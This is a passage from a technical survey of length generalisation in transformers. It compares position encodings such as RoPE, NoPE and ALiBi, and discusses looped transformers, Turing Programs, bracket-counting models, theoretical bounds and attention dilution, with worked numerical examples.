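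This search becomes ambiguous when a run of tokens occurs twice. If a model matches on two tokens while copying 739735, the search after the first 73 finds both the 9 and the 5. Matching on more tokens helps, but longer strings contain more repeats. About 4% of random 100-digit strings contain a repeated five-digit run, while a random 1,000-digit string contains about five matching pairs of such runs on average. The search fails completely on a long string of identical letters, because the letters it matches on are the same however many the model has copied. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even though every distance the encoding uses occurred in training.

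Calibrated attention biases supply the alignment more directly. In Lee's account, Duan and colleagues set fixed biases that imitate attention patterns known to extrapolate. To copy an n-token string, for example, a bias could favour the token n places back. Lee objects that this decides the extrapolation in advance. Delétang and colleagues provide similar help to their Tape-RNN, a recurrent network with an external memory. They supply the input length in both training and testing, and the network can jump that distance along its memory.

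### Turing Programs

Hou and colleagues base a more general method on copying. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time, so each state of the tape is almost a copy of the last. In a Turing Program, the model likewise writes out a calculation as a series of slightly altered copies. The table shows the earlier sum in their format for addition, with digits in the usual order.

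| Line the model reads or writes | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 653+274 | The question |
| 65d+27e(0,7) | 3 + 4 = 7, carry 0 |
| 6f+2h(1,27) | 5 + 7 = 12, write 2, carry 1 |
| g+c(0,927) | 6 + 2 + 1 = 9, carry 0 |
| 927 | The answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits being added. The brackets contain the carry and the result so far. Each new line drops the digits just used and marks the next pair, so the model never has to search for a column by its number.

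A 150-million-parameter model with Hard-ALiBi, trained on numbers of up to 50 digits, got 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. In separate experiments, models also trained on up to 50 digits multiplied 100-digit numbers by one- or three-digit numbers with about 97% accuracy. Another model learned to fit a line by gradient descent, adjusting the line after each data point. After training on up to 50 points, it was over 95% accurate on 80, counting small rounding errors as correct.

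In this format, a 100-digit sum takes about 16,000 tokens, but the model can attend to only the latest 500 at any moment, the same limit as in training. No line is much longer than 200 tokens, and the distance from a token to its copy in the previous line is roughly twice what it was in training. The experiment is therefore good evidence of generalisation to longer distances, but it doesn't test attention over a longer context.

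Hou and colleagues also proved that a program of transformer-like operations, with a number of lines proportional to n, can simulate a Turing machine for a number of steps exponential in n. The proof assumes that no run of n tokens repeats and that the machine stays within the space of its input, so it doesn't cover the repeats that cause problems for Hard-ALiBi. In a test on ten randomly generated Turing machines, models predicted the next state almost perfectly for tapes two to three times as long as those in training. Each prediction covered only one step, and they note that errors could build up over many.

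Results on long sums varied considerably across five training runs, though less than Zhou and colleagues' results did. Hou and colleagues describe the written calculations as long and cumbersome, and regard their results mainly as theoretical evidence that length generalisation is possible.

### Looped transformers

Writing out a calculation gives a model more computing steps at the cost of more text. A looped transformer gets extra steps by applying the same layers repeatedly before it answers. In the version of Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, the state h starts at zero, and each pass adds the input e again before applying the layers M:

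h(t + 1) = M(h(t) + e)

The number of passes depends on the length of the input. A procedure for copying the string 101, for example, could shift it one place to the right in each pass, so that three passes bring it to where the answer belongs. A procedure for finding the parity of a string could process one bit per pass. Fan and colleagues use no position encoding, and their model produces the whole answer at once after the last pass.

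Training requires the correct number of passes for each example, but not the intermediate results. The model is trained to produce its answer after seven passes for a 7-bit string and after eight for an 8-bit string. Because every pass uses the same layers, this training encourages the layers to learn a step that works at any point in the calculation.

Fan and colleagues trained models on six tasks, with five runs for each, using inputs of fewer than 20 symbols. Accuracy on parity was nearly perfect even beyond 40 bits. On copying and addition, it was still almost perfect ten symbols past the training length, where ordinary transformers failed. Models that adjusted the number of passes to the input generally did better than those that always ran the same number.

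Lee states that this model's accuracy drops to zero if it runs for more or fewer passes than the correct number. Fan and colleagues' results contradict the claim about extra passes on four of their six tasks. On addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string, the answer stayed right for some passes after the model had reached it, although the training didn't require this. On parity and on counting the ones in a string, accuracy was much more sensitive to extra passes. Lee attributes the sensitivity to the model shifting tokens into their output positions. If the model literally shifted tokens on every pass, one extra pass would spoil a copy, so the trained model must have learned a procedure that stops changing the answer once it is in place.

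Lee also says that someone must supply the number of passes at test time. Fan and colleagues' main results do use the known number, but they also tested a stopping rule that doesn't need it. The model runs up to a maximum number of passes, and the rule picks the pass with the most confident answer:

T = the t that minimises loss(output after t passes, most likely tokens after t passes)

If the model gives each token of its answer a probability of 0.6 after 25 passes, the loss is 0.51 per token. If the probability is 0.99 after 30 passes, the loss is 0.01, so the rule picks the answer from pass 30 over the one from pass 25.

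The rule worked well when Fan and colleagues averaged the loss over the whole test set for a given length. When they applied it to one input at a time, as a user with a single question must, it did almost as well on the four tasks with stable answers but worse on the other two. The rule removes only part of the outside help, because training still requires the right number of passes.

### Why more passes may not help

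Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied what happens inside looped transformers on longer problems. In their main task, the model is given a starting entity and a list of relations, and must follow the relations in order through a network of facts and name the last entity. No relation leads from two different entities to the same one, so an error at any step changes the final answer.

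Two kinds of model were compared, both trained on walks of up to 11 relations. One follows Fan and colleagues' design, which ties the number of passes to the input length. The other follows a design by Kohli and colleagues (2026), which receives the input only once. In training, it makes a random number of passes, from 2 to 8, regardless of input length. Neither model has a position encoding.

| Relations in the walk | 11 | 19 | 29 |
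|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, passes tied to length | 100% | 70.3% | 1.6% |
| Accuracy, independent passes, best number | 96.9% | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Best number of passes | 9 | 15 | 14 |

Liang and colleagues chose the best number of passes after seeing the results, which makes the second model look better than it is. The two models also differ in other ways, such as how they normalise their states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the number of passes is set. Extra passes can reduce accuracy. On walks of 19 relations, the second model's accuracy fell from 40.6% with 15 passes to 23.4% with 30.

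Errors accumulate over longer walks, but the individual steps must also become less reliable. If the first model's 70.3% accuracy at 19 relations came from a constant error rate per step, its accuracy at 29 would be about 58%, far above the actual 1.6%.

In the model whose number of passes is tied to length, the vector at the answer position holds the current entity, and each pass selects the next relation and applies it. Part of each relation's vector marks whether the model has already used that relation. Liang and colleagues tested this marker on relation 14 of a longer walk by replacing the relation's vector with its value two passes after the model used it. Accuracy at that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. It returned to 93.8% when they added the average difference between the vectors of unused and used relations, measured at relations 5 to 11. The marker therefore works beyond the training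 range, but it weakens at later relations. Its strength on their scale is about 28 up to relation 15, 16.1 at relation 21 and 9.1 at relation 23.

Longer inputs also damage the state at the answer position. Liang and colleagues compared walks of 29 relations with walks made of their first 19. At steps 12 to 19, where the correct entities are identical, accuracy was 84.0% in the shorter walks and 5.5% in the longer ones. Copying the state at the answer position from the shorter walk into the longer one just before each step raised the longer walk's accuracy to 83.6%. The damage had therefore built up in the state over earlier passes. The number of tokens competing for attention at that step can't by itself explain the failure, because all 29 relations were still present when accuracy recovered.

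The second model instead stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it, and the calculation moves along the input by one or two positions per pass. The next step can use an entity only for a limited time. After that, the vector still contains the entity, but in a form that the step can't use. In one test, the researchers could still read the right entity from its vector five passes later in 96.9% of cases, but the model's score for the next step had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding the average difference between newly computed and older vectors raised the score to 0.698.

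Adding passes may not extend a learned procedure, because the layers have to produce the right intermediate result in a form that later passes can use, and they are trained to do this only for the numbers of passes included in training. The models also do not reliably recover from errors. When the first model was tested on 64 walks of 29 relations, it made an intermediate error on every walk. It later returned to the right entity in 22 of them, but it always went wrong again and never gave the right final answer.

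A model that succeeds on long inputs may not be following every step. In another task, the model multiplies a number by a given factor at each step, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number M. If M is 50 and two factors in a row are 10, a starting number s becomes 100s + 11, which leaves a remainder of 11 whatever s was. The model can then ignore everything before those two steps. Both designs generalised more often when M was composite, which allows such shortcuts, than when it was prime. In several composite cases, the models gave correct answers even though the early intermediate results were hard to find in their states.

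### A loop that counts brackets

Intermediate results can't drift if the model restores them to an exact form after every pass. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents a small looped model that does this. It evaluates expressions with brackets, such as ((2+3)*4), from the inside out. Its position encoding counts brackets from the left, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. It also counts from the right with the signs reversed, then takes the larger count at each token.

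| Token | ( | ( | 2 | + | 3 | ) | * | 4 | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Count from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tokens with the highest count form the innermost expression, (2+3). The model computes its value, 5, writes it in place of the plus sign and erases the rest of the expression. The next pass evaluates (5*4), which gives 0 because this task keeps only the last digit. No brackets are left, so the model stops.

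If several expressions share the highest count, the model evaluates them all in the same pass. Attention stays within each expression and doesn't use a softmax, so extra text elsewhere can't dilute it. The model needs one pass for each level of brackets, and the problems in these experiments had far fewer levels than tokens. The arithmetic problems with 30 levels averaged 8,509 tokens.

Ito and colleagues trained the model on expressions with one or two levels of brackets and tested it on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30. It solved all of them in arithmetic, Boolean logic and ListOps, a task with nested operations such as finding the largest of several digits. The longest input had 41,389 tokens. Training reached this solution in all ten runs for arithmetic and in nine of ten for each of the other tasks. The models have between 280 and 4,416 parameters.

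The bracket count reaches 30 although it never exceeded 2 in training. This does no harm because the model only uses the count to find which tokens have the highest value, and 30 is higher than 29 just as 2 is higher than 1. Ito and colleagues describe the encoding as a variant of CoPE. Its gates can only be −1, 0 or 1, which avoids CoPE's small counting errors. The model also rounds its output after each pass to exact token vectors or zeros, so the next pass receives a state in the same form as a new problem. The models studied by Liang and colleagues don't guarantee this.

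For comparison, Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers on the same problems and gave them the correct number of passes at test time. On new problems at depth 2, these models scored 97% or more, except for one score of 73% for RoPE on arithmetic. The table shows their percentage accuracy on deeper problems.

| Model | Arithmetic, depth 3 | Arithmetic, depth 10 | Boolean, depth 3 | Boolean, depth 10 | ListOps, depth 3 | ListOps, depth 10 |
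|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Looped, learned positions | 10 | 5 | 55 | 48 | 37 | 7 |
| Looped, RoPE | 18 | 0 | 50 | 12 | 43 | 8 |
| Looped, FIRE | 23 | 3 | 61 | 44 | 38 | 12 |
| Bracket counting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

FIRE had a small lead at depth 3 on arithmetic and Boolean logic, but all three encodings scored near or below chance by depth 10. The correct number of passes was evidently not enough. But the comparison is limited because the baselines were trained as briefly as the new model. For arithmetic and ListOps, only one run in five with each encoding learned the training problems well enough to count. Ito and colleagues don't claim that longer training would make no difference. Two levels of brackets also give an ordinary model very little evidence for inferring a general procedure.

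Much of the new model's success comes from its design. It learns which symbols open and close an expression, which tokens to combine and what each operation gives, but the running count, the search for the highest count and the rule for stopping are built in. The method also requires brackets around every operation, and these supply the structure much as index hints supply an alignment. The model's calculating layer receives each innermost expression as an unordered collection of tokens, so it couldn't tell 5 − 3 from 3 − 5. Ito and colleagues say the model doesn't directly support long addition with carries either, although the Abacus and looped models above handle it.

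### Knowing when to stop

A learned stopping rule has to work on calculations that need more passes than those in training. The absence of brackets reliably marks a finished calculation, whether after two passes or 30. A rule learned from examples might instead depend on the usual number of passes in training, and would then stop long calculations too early. Two older looped designs, the Universal Transformer and PonderNet, use learned stopping rules and face this risk.

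Fan and colleagues' confidence rule avoids a fixed step count, but it works only if the model is more confident in its final answer than in any unfinished one. Choosing when to stop is easier if the answer stays stable once reached, because stopping a little late does no harm. Parity is harder because each new bit can reverse the answer and an unfinished result looks like a finished one.

Even a perfect stopping rule can't help if the calculation never reaches the right answer. When Liang and colleagues used the answers to choose the best number of passes for walks of 29 relations, accuracy was still only 3.1%. Choosing the number separately for each walk might do somewhat better, but at this length the steps themselves are the larger problem.

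## Controlled tests on lengths and distances not seen in training

Index hints and looped layers change so much about a model that the effect of its position encoding is hard to isolate. Other researchers train transformers that differ only in their encoding and test them on inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. RoPE comes last in one recent study and is nearly perfect in another, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because one study changes the distance between related tokens and the other changes the length of the input.

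### Five encodings on ten tasks

In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers of about 107 million parameters from scratch, with the same settings for sinusoidal absolute positions, T5's bias, ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE. The ten tasks were copying, reversing, addition, evaluating polynomials, sorting, summing digits, parity, following a chain of assignments such as b = −a, and two older sets of artificial commands, SCAN and PCFG. For all tasks except SCAN and PCFG, training examples ranged in length from 1 to 20 and test examples from 1 to 40. They trained each combination of task and encoding three times.

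Most models were perfect or nearly perfect within the training length, and clear differences appeared only on longer inputs. NoPE had the best average rank, with T5's bias close behind. ALiBi was in the middle, and RoPE did only slightly better than absolute positions, which came last. An average rank doesn't show how large the gaps are, and the tests went only to twice the training length. The longer inputs also combined new positions, new distances and more tokens, so the ranking can't isolate the cause of RoPE's poor results.

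The choice of encoding still mattered when models wrote out intermediate steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried several formats for these steps on the mathematical tasks, and only addition benefited. When writing out addition in full, models with NoPE or T5's bias attended to both near and distant tokens, those with ALiBi attended mostly to near ones, and those with RoPE or absolute positions showed no preference for either. NoPE and T5's bias also did best on this task, perhaps because each written step depends on both the previous step and the original numbers.

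The same researchers later trained three models of about a billion parameters on code, one each with RoPE, NoPE and ALiBi, using a context of 1,024 tokens. RoPE's perplexity rose steeply beyond that length. NoPE and ALiBi did equally well up to almost twice the training length, and ALiBi was steadier after that. The three models performed identically when fine-tuned on the original tasks, but those tasks are much shorter than 1,024 tokens, so this comparison did not test length generalisation.

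### How a model without position encoding measures distance

As explained earlier, a NoPE head that attends evenly can recover position t from the start-of-text marker's weight of 1/t. Kazemnejad and colleagues also proved that later layers can turn positions into distances. For example, suppose the first layer has written each token's position into its vector. If the query at position i then contains the entries (1, −i) and the key at position j contains (j, 1), these entries add

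(1, −i) · (j, 1) = j − i

to the attention score. This is a penalty proportional to distance, as in ALiBi.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Kazemnejad and colleagues therefore compared the attention patterns of trained models on SCAN. In each layer, they measured the distance between two models as the distance between their most similar heads, one from each model. NoPE's patterns were closest to those of T5's bias and furthest from those of RoPE and absolute positions. This suggests that NoPE learns some form of relative encoding, although two models can appear similar on this measure if only one pair of heads per layer is similar.

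The position signal gets weaker on long inputs. The weight 1/t changes by 0.0024 between tokens 20 and 21, but only 0.000025 between tokens 200 and 201. A head trained on sequences of 20 tokens learns from weights of 0.05 and above, but must also handle smaller weights on longer sequences. NoPE avoids unfamiliar angles and penalties, but it can still overfit to the positions in its training data.

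### New distances in sequences of the same length

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept every sequence at 256 tokens and varied only the delay before the model had to copy earlier numbers. Each sequence consisted of random numbers with occasional markers. One marker followed the ten numbers to be remembered, and a second showed where the model had to write them out. The two markers were 15 to 25 positions apart in training and up to 120 apart in testing. In a harder version, the model had to copy only the even numbers. The models had eight layers with eight heads each.

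NoPE, ALiBi and RoPE were all highly accurate at the training delays. At other delays, NoPE did best and RoPE worst, on both versions of the task.

This design changes how far back the model must copy from without introducing new positions or distances. A 256-token training sequence already contains every position and distance that can occur in a test, and the number of tokens available to attention stays the same. RoPE therefore produces no unfamiliar angles, and dilution is no worse than in training. If the markers are d positions apart, each number to be copied is d + 10 positions behind the token the model has just read, so a delay of 60 puts it 70 positions back. There were tokens at that distance throughout training, but the model never had to copy them. This means unfamiliar angles can't be the only reason for RoPE's poor generalisation.

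To see whether more varied training would help, Nevermann and Gros trained models on delays from 0 up to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. Wider ranges gave better accuracy at new delays, but with diminishing returns. They measured this with the ratio

P = (sum of accuracies at delays beyond the training range) / (sum of accuracies within it)

P fell as the number of training delays increased. It would have stayed constant if doubling the number of delays had doubled accuracy beyond the training range, so each extra delay improved generalisation less than the one before.

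Distances learned on one task sometimes carried over to another. In one experiment, the models learned full copying at delays of 15 to 25 and even-number copying at delays of 45 to 55. With NoPE and ALiBi, full copying improved at delays around 45 to 55, where only the other task had training examples, but got worse within its own training range. RoPE showed little transfer and no such decline.

NoPE's lead is based on results from the best of five training runs, although Nevermann and Gros report only minor differences between runs. In small models, NoPE struggled to learn even the delays used in training, while ALiBi and RoPE were much more stable.

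NoPE may also have succeeded without measuring distance any better. At every step, the model receives the correct earlier numbers, even after a mistake. After two numbers, it could find its place by matching that pair, as Hard-ALiBi models do, regardless of the delay. With about 128 different numbers, the chance that a given pair also occurs elsewhere in 256 random tokens is under 2%. Nevermann and Gros did not examine individual heads, so we can't tell from their results whether NoPE worked this way.

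### A fixed distance in longer sequences

Singh and colleagues tested longer sequences while keeping the relevant distance fixed. They trained a one-head model on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token K places before the last one. With K = 1, RoPE's accuracy was 100% at 12 tokens and 83% at 48, averaged over eight runs. With a learned table of absolute positions, accuracy fell to about 7% as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, compared with 5% for guessing.

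A larger, two-layer model had to shift a whole sequence by three places. With RoPE, it was still 100% accurate at 48 tokens. With the learned table, it scored 37%, about what it would score if it got the 16 trained positions right and guessed at the other 32.

Singh and colleagues explain the difference by the solution that training selects from the many that fit short sequences. In the trained RoPE heads, the keys of all tokens have a large component in common, whatever the token is. The queries have the same component, already turned through the angle that corresponds to K tokens. Averaged over tokens, the score at distance t is then proportional to

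Σₙ pₙ cos((t − K)θₙ)

where θₙ is the rotation speed of pair n and pₙ is that pair's share of the common component. At t = K every cosine equals 1, so the score is at its highest. The formula doesn't contain the sequence length, so the head prefers the same distance in a sequence of any length. For K = 3, the common component accounted for 80% of the keys' energy and 86% of the queries', compared with 1.6% if there were no shared direction.

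The learned table has no such rule. Its vectors beyond the 16th position are untrained, and the head keeps attending to a position among the first 16. Stretching the table after training, or reusing its last entry, left accuracy at chance.

Dilution still weakens the RoPE head. Singh and colleagues fitted the attention weight on the right token in a sequence of L tokens with

a(L) = 1 / (α + c(L − 1))

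For K = 3, α is 1.00 and c is 0.0096, which gives a weight of 87% at 16 tokens and 69% at 48. If the same curve held at 1,000 tokens, the weight would be 9%. The paper suggests that dilution also explains why large RoPE models degrade on long texts. But unmodified large models usually fail soon after their training length, and unfamiliar angles fit such a sudden failure better than a gradual loss of weight does.

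The best evidence that it matters which solution training selects comes from a version without the softmax. With the same encoding and task, it scored 96% within the training lengths but 7% at 48 tokens. Training had fitted the scores at the distances in the data and left those at greater distances almost arbitrary. With the softmax, the common component appeared and the model generalised, but Singh and colleagues have not proved that training must produce this component. The learned table's failure can be explained without considering which solution training selects, because no training method could learn the right vectors for positions missing from the data.

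### Why the two results do not conflict

| | Singh and colleagues | Nevermann and Gros |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length in the test | New | Same as in training |
| Distance to the right token | Same as in training | New |
| Result for RoPE | Near perfect | Worst of three encodings |

With RoPE, a head that has learned to attend 30 tokens back will do so at any length. This is why RoPE succeeds in the first study, but it is a handicap in the second, where the right token may be 70 back. To copy at a new delay, the model has to work out the distance from the text and rotate the query to match. Singh and colleagues showed that one head can switch between distances of 1 and 3 when a signal token indicates which to use, but both distances appeared in the training data.

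Singh and colleagues did not test NoPE, so its success in the second study doesn't contradict their results either. In a one-layer model without position encoding, identical tokens get identical scores wherever they are, so a single head can't pick out the token K places back. NoPE models need more layers to build up information about position.

A rescaling that helps with one kind of task can hurt the other. Position interpolation at a scale of 2 halves every rotation speed but leaves the learned queries unchanged. The peak in the formula above therefore moves from K to 2K, so a head that attended 3 tokens back now attends 6 back. This is correct only if the relevant distances double with the length of the text, rather than staying fixed. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* reaches the same conclusion from a more general theory, in which interpolation works when the test distances are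 stretched versions of the training distances. It also finds that the training data determine which rotation speeds a model relies on. The best speed is roughly 1/W radians per token for dependencies spread over W tokens, so a model trained on a narrow range of delays may rely on speeds that suit only that range.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, found both patterns in one study. They trained models to classify strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They measured the greatest length up to which a model made no errors, averaged over 15 runs for each setting. They tried seven rotary bases.

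When models had to tell whether a string starts with "a", which can require looking back hundreds of symbols, NoPE averaged 470.5 and RoPE averaged between 146.9 and 402.9, depending on the base. When they had to tell whether a string contains "ab" anywhere, NoPE averaged 92.9 and RoPE between 46.1 and 61.9. RoPE beat NoPE at six of the seven bases when the task was to tell whether a string ends with "a", since the relevant symbol is then always at the same distance from the end. But with the usual base of 10,000, RoPE averaged only 45.5 on this task, barely beyond the training length. This measure is much stricter than average accuracy because a single error ends the count.

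Jerad and colleagues prove that RoPE can imitate an instruction to look k tokens back, but only up to a length that depends on numerical precision, because other distances eventually produce almost the same angle. In the earlier example of the fastest pair, a token 25 positions from the target gets 99.1% of the target's score, and one 44 positions away gets 99.98%. Real heads combine many pairs, so the problem appears only at longer lengths. Jerad and colleagues recommend leaving some entries unrotated, so that a model can look for a symbol at any distance and still find its neighbours, but they did not test this.

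### What position alone can achieve

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* tries to predict such results before any transformer is trained. It considers one head that uses only position. The method fits this head to a task at length 20, applies it unchanged to a longer sequence, and measures α, the share of new positions at which the highest score still falls on the right token.

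The paper covers seven tasks. In four, the correct token is a fixed distance back (1, 2, 3 or 5), and in one it is always the first token. The other two are copying and reversing, where the distance grows with the sequence's length or varies within the sequence. The predictions for a single head are as follows.

| Encoding | Fixed distance | First token | Copying and reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
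| RoPE | Generalises | Fails increasingly with length | Fails |
| ALiBi | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learned absolute | Fails | Generalises | Fails |
| Sinusoidal | Fails increasingly with length | Generalises | Fails |
| NoPE | Fails | Fails | Fails |

ALiBi fails to attend at fixed distances because its penalty changes linearly with distance, and a linear function is highest at one end of its range. Position alone therefore cannot make the previous token score higher than both the current token and the first one.

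The main theorem is that a head whose relative encoding curve has a single highest peak generalises only if nearly all new positions require the same distance and the curve can peak at that distance. Copying the first half of a sequence into the second half requires a distance of 10 at length 20 and 30 at length 60, so no single peak suits both lengths. The delays of Nevermann and Gros present a milder form of the same difficulty.

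The single-peak condition matters because a curve that rises steadily with distance is always highest at the first token, and RoPE's slowest wave rises over thousands of tokens. A RoPE head could therefore attend to the first token at all the lengths tested, but the fit at length 20 produces a different curve. With that curve, α falls from 0.80 at 30 tokens to 0.20 at 60 and 0.04 at 512.

To check the predictions, the researchers trained small transformers with five encodings on the seven tasks. They used three model sizes, five test lengths from 30 to 80 and five runs each, for a total of 2,625 measurements. Only the 875 from models with one layer and one head match the theory's assumptions. In these models, six of the 35 combinations of encoding and task generalised, with an accuracy of at least 50%. All six had an α of 1.00, and none of the others had an α above 0.36.

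The separation is clean, but most combinations were easy to predict. As the paper acknowledges, a rule of thumb that pairs relative encodings with fixed distances and absolute encodings with fixed positions predicted the results almost as well. α adds an explanation of why the rule holds. The table compares α with accuracy in per cent at 60 tokens.

| Encoding and task | α | One layer, one head | Two layers, four heads |
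|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, five tokens back | 1.00 | 100 | 97 |
| RoPE, copying | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Sinusoidal, three tokens back | 0.25 | 22 | 11 |
| Learned absolute, first token | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Learned absolute, previous token | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| ALiBi, previous token | 0 | 18 | 100 |
| NoPE, first token | 0 | 16 | 100 |

When α was high, the larger models still generalised successfully in well over 90% of cases, but they no longer always failed when α was low. ALiBi and NoPE solved tasks that a single head using only position cannot solve, because extra layers and heads let them use content as well. The theory is therefore compatible with NoPE's success in the eight-layer models of Nevermann and Gros. It also does not cover tasks such as addition and sorting, where the right token depends on content.

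### Existence, identification and training

A claim that an encoding "can generalise" may mean that suitable weights exist, that short examples are enough to identify the right solution, or that training finds it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

The architecture determines whether any weights can solve a task. No weights let a single ALiBi head find the previous token by position alone, so more data or better training wouldn't help. There is also a proof that some weights let a model with NoPE represent distances.

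The training data determine which rules can be distinguished. Suppose one rule accepts every string that contains an a, and another does the same but rejects strings with 1,000 or more a's. The two rules agree on every string shorter than 1,000 symbols. Likewise, training delays of 15 to 25 tokens fit both "go back to the previous marker" and "look for a marker 15 to 25 tokens back". Training on more delays excludes more of these narrow rules, but there is always another that fits. A learned position table is the extreme case, because any values for its untrained rows fit the training data equally well.

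Training can fail to find a solution even when one exists. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* proves that, for sinusoidal positions, some curve finds the previous token at every length. But the curve fitted at length 20 is right at only 45% of the new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128.

Jerad and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model must decide whether a string has an even number of symbols. They designed a version of RoPE whose rotations repeat exactly after a fixed number of tokens, and its best run was perfect up to 500 symbols. A sinusoidal encoding with the same repetition can provably solve the task too, but even its best run did no better than guessing. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that results on long addition varied between training runs, even though the models had the same architecture and data.

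### What generalisation bounds cover

Some theorists have tried to guarantee length generalisation in advance. Most of this work uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) summarises the main result: if C-RASP can express a task, an idealised learner that trains on longer and longer inputs will eventually find a solution that generalises. The guarantee covers NoPE and absolute encodings, but not RoPE.

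In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can calculate, from the size of the program, a training length sufficient for generalisation to longer inputs, even for models with two layers. The required length grows faster than any computable function of program size. Their learner is given every possible string up to the training length and fits them all perfectly, so ordinary training can hardly have a better guarantee.

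Yang and colleagues show that a sufficient length does exist if the model calculates with fixed numerical precision, as real computers do. This length is exponential in the size of the program, and some programs need a length that great. In the rule with 1,000 a's, for example, each extra binary digit in the number makes the program only slightly longer but doubles the length of the strings needed to test it. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves that the number of training examples needed can also be exponential.

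*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) combines the two requirements for fixed-precision models without position encoding. Its bound has a threshold length C that depends on model size. Below C, no number of examples guarantees generalisation. At exactly C, with an alphabet of s symbols, the bound requires sᶜ times a base number of examples. At length s × C, it requires at most twice the base number. With two symbols and C = 10, doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the requirement from 1,024 times the base number to at most twice that number.

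In experiments with ordinary training, models needed far fewer examples when the examples were longer, although Henry and colleagues kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. The bound is too loose to give realistic figures for a particular model.

Among relative encodings, these results are easiest to extend to ALiBi, which Henry and colleagues expect to behave much like attention restricted to a local window. RoPE is harder because the exact theory covers only rotations that repeat after a whole number of tokens. The rotations in ordinary RoPE never do, because one radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn. Jerad and colleagues describe what a head can do with ordinary RoPE, but their result is guaranteed only up to a certain length.

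The negative result probably also applies to RoPE models, at least those that leave some entries unrotated, since these can do whatever a NoPE model can. None of these bounds gives a sufficient training length for the RoPE models in use.

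## Failures that remain when the encoding is held fixed

Most experiments described so far changed only the position encoding. Some recent studies hold the encoding fixed and vary other factors. They find that the attention function, the way a model selects text and the amount of training can each determine whether the model works on long inputs.

### Attention dilution

Suppose one key scores 10 above all the others, which have equal scores. Among n tokens, its share of the attention is

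a = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

If one token's attention score is 10 higher than the score shared by all the others, that token receives 73% of the attention weight among 8,192 tokens but only 4% among 524,288. To keep its share at 73%, its lead would have to grow by ln 64, to about 14.2. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) derives the formula for a lead of any size.

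A lead of 10 is large by the standards of real models. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest scores on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. A head with a gap of 5.7 can give a single token at most 3.5% of its attention among 8,192 tokens.

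Veličković and colleagues also proved that dilution is unavoidable if scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores among n tokens differ by at most δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ / n. RoPE doesn't help, because rotation doesn't change the lengths of queries and keys, so it can't push scores past these limits. The proof doesn't cover ALiBi, whose penalty has no limit, but ALiBi avoids dilution only by giving distant text almost no weight.

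A model could learn larger gaps between scores, but this requires larger weights in its query and key matrices. According to Veličković and colleagues, large weights encourage overfitting and make it more likely that the wrong token scores highest, so attending only to the highest-scoring token is not a safe remedy either.

### Scaling scores with length

Chiang and Cholak proposed multiplying every attention score by the logarithm of the input length n. A lead of c then multiplies a key's weight by nᶜ instead of eᶜ, so the weight can grow as fast as the number of competing tokens. If the multiplier in the example above is 1 at 8,192 tokens and grows in proportion to ln n, the lead at 524,288 tokens is 14.6, and the key gets 81% of the attention.

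They tested scaling on a task where the model must decide whether a string of bits starts with 1. A standard transformer trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000. With scaling, accuracy at length 1,000 was perfect for every training length tried. The gain was much smaller in English-to-Vietnamese translation. After training on sentences of up to 20 tokens, scaling raised the BLEU score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when training covered all lengths.

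Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, explain why the multiplier should grow with the logarithm. In their simplest model, a token has similarity 1 with itself and similarity ρ with every other token, and the multiplier is γ ln n. The share of attention that a token gives itself is

n^γ / (n^γ + (n − 1) n^(γρ))

With ρ = 0.5, this share is 1% for γ = 1, 50% for γ = 2 and 99% for γ = 3 at 10,000 tokens, and 0.1%, 50% and 99.9% at a million tokens. As the text grows, attention approaches an average over the whole text if γ is below the threshold 1/(1 − ρ), while above it each token comes to attend only to itself, so attention passes no information between tokens.

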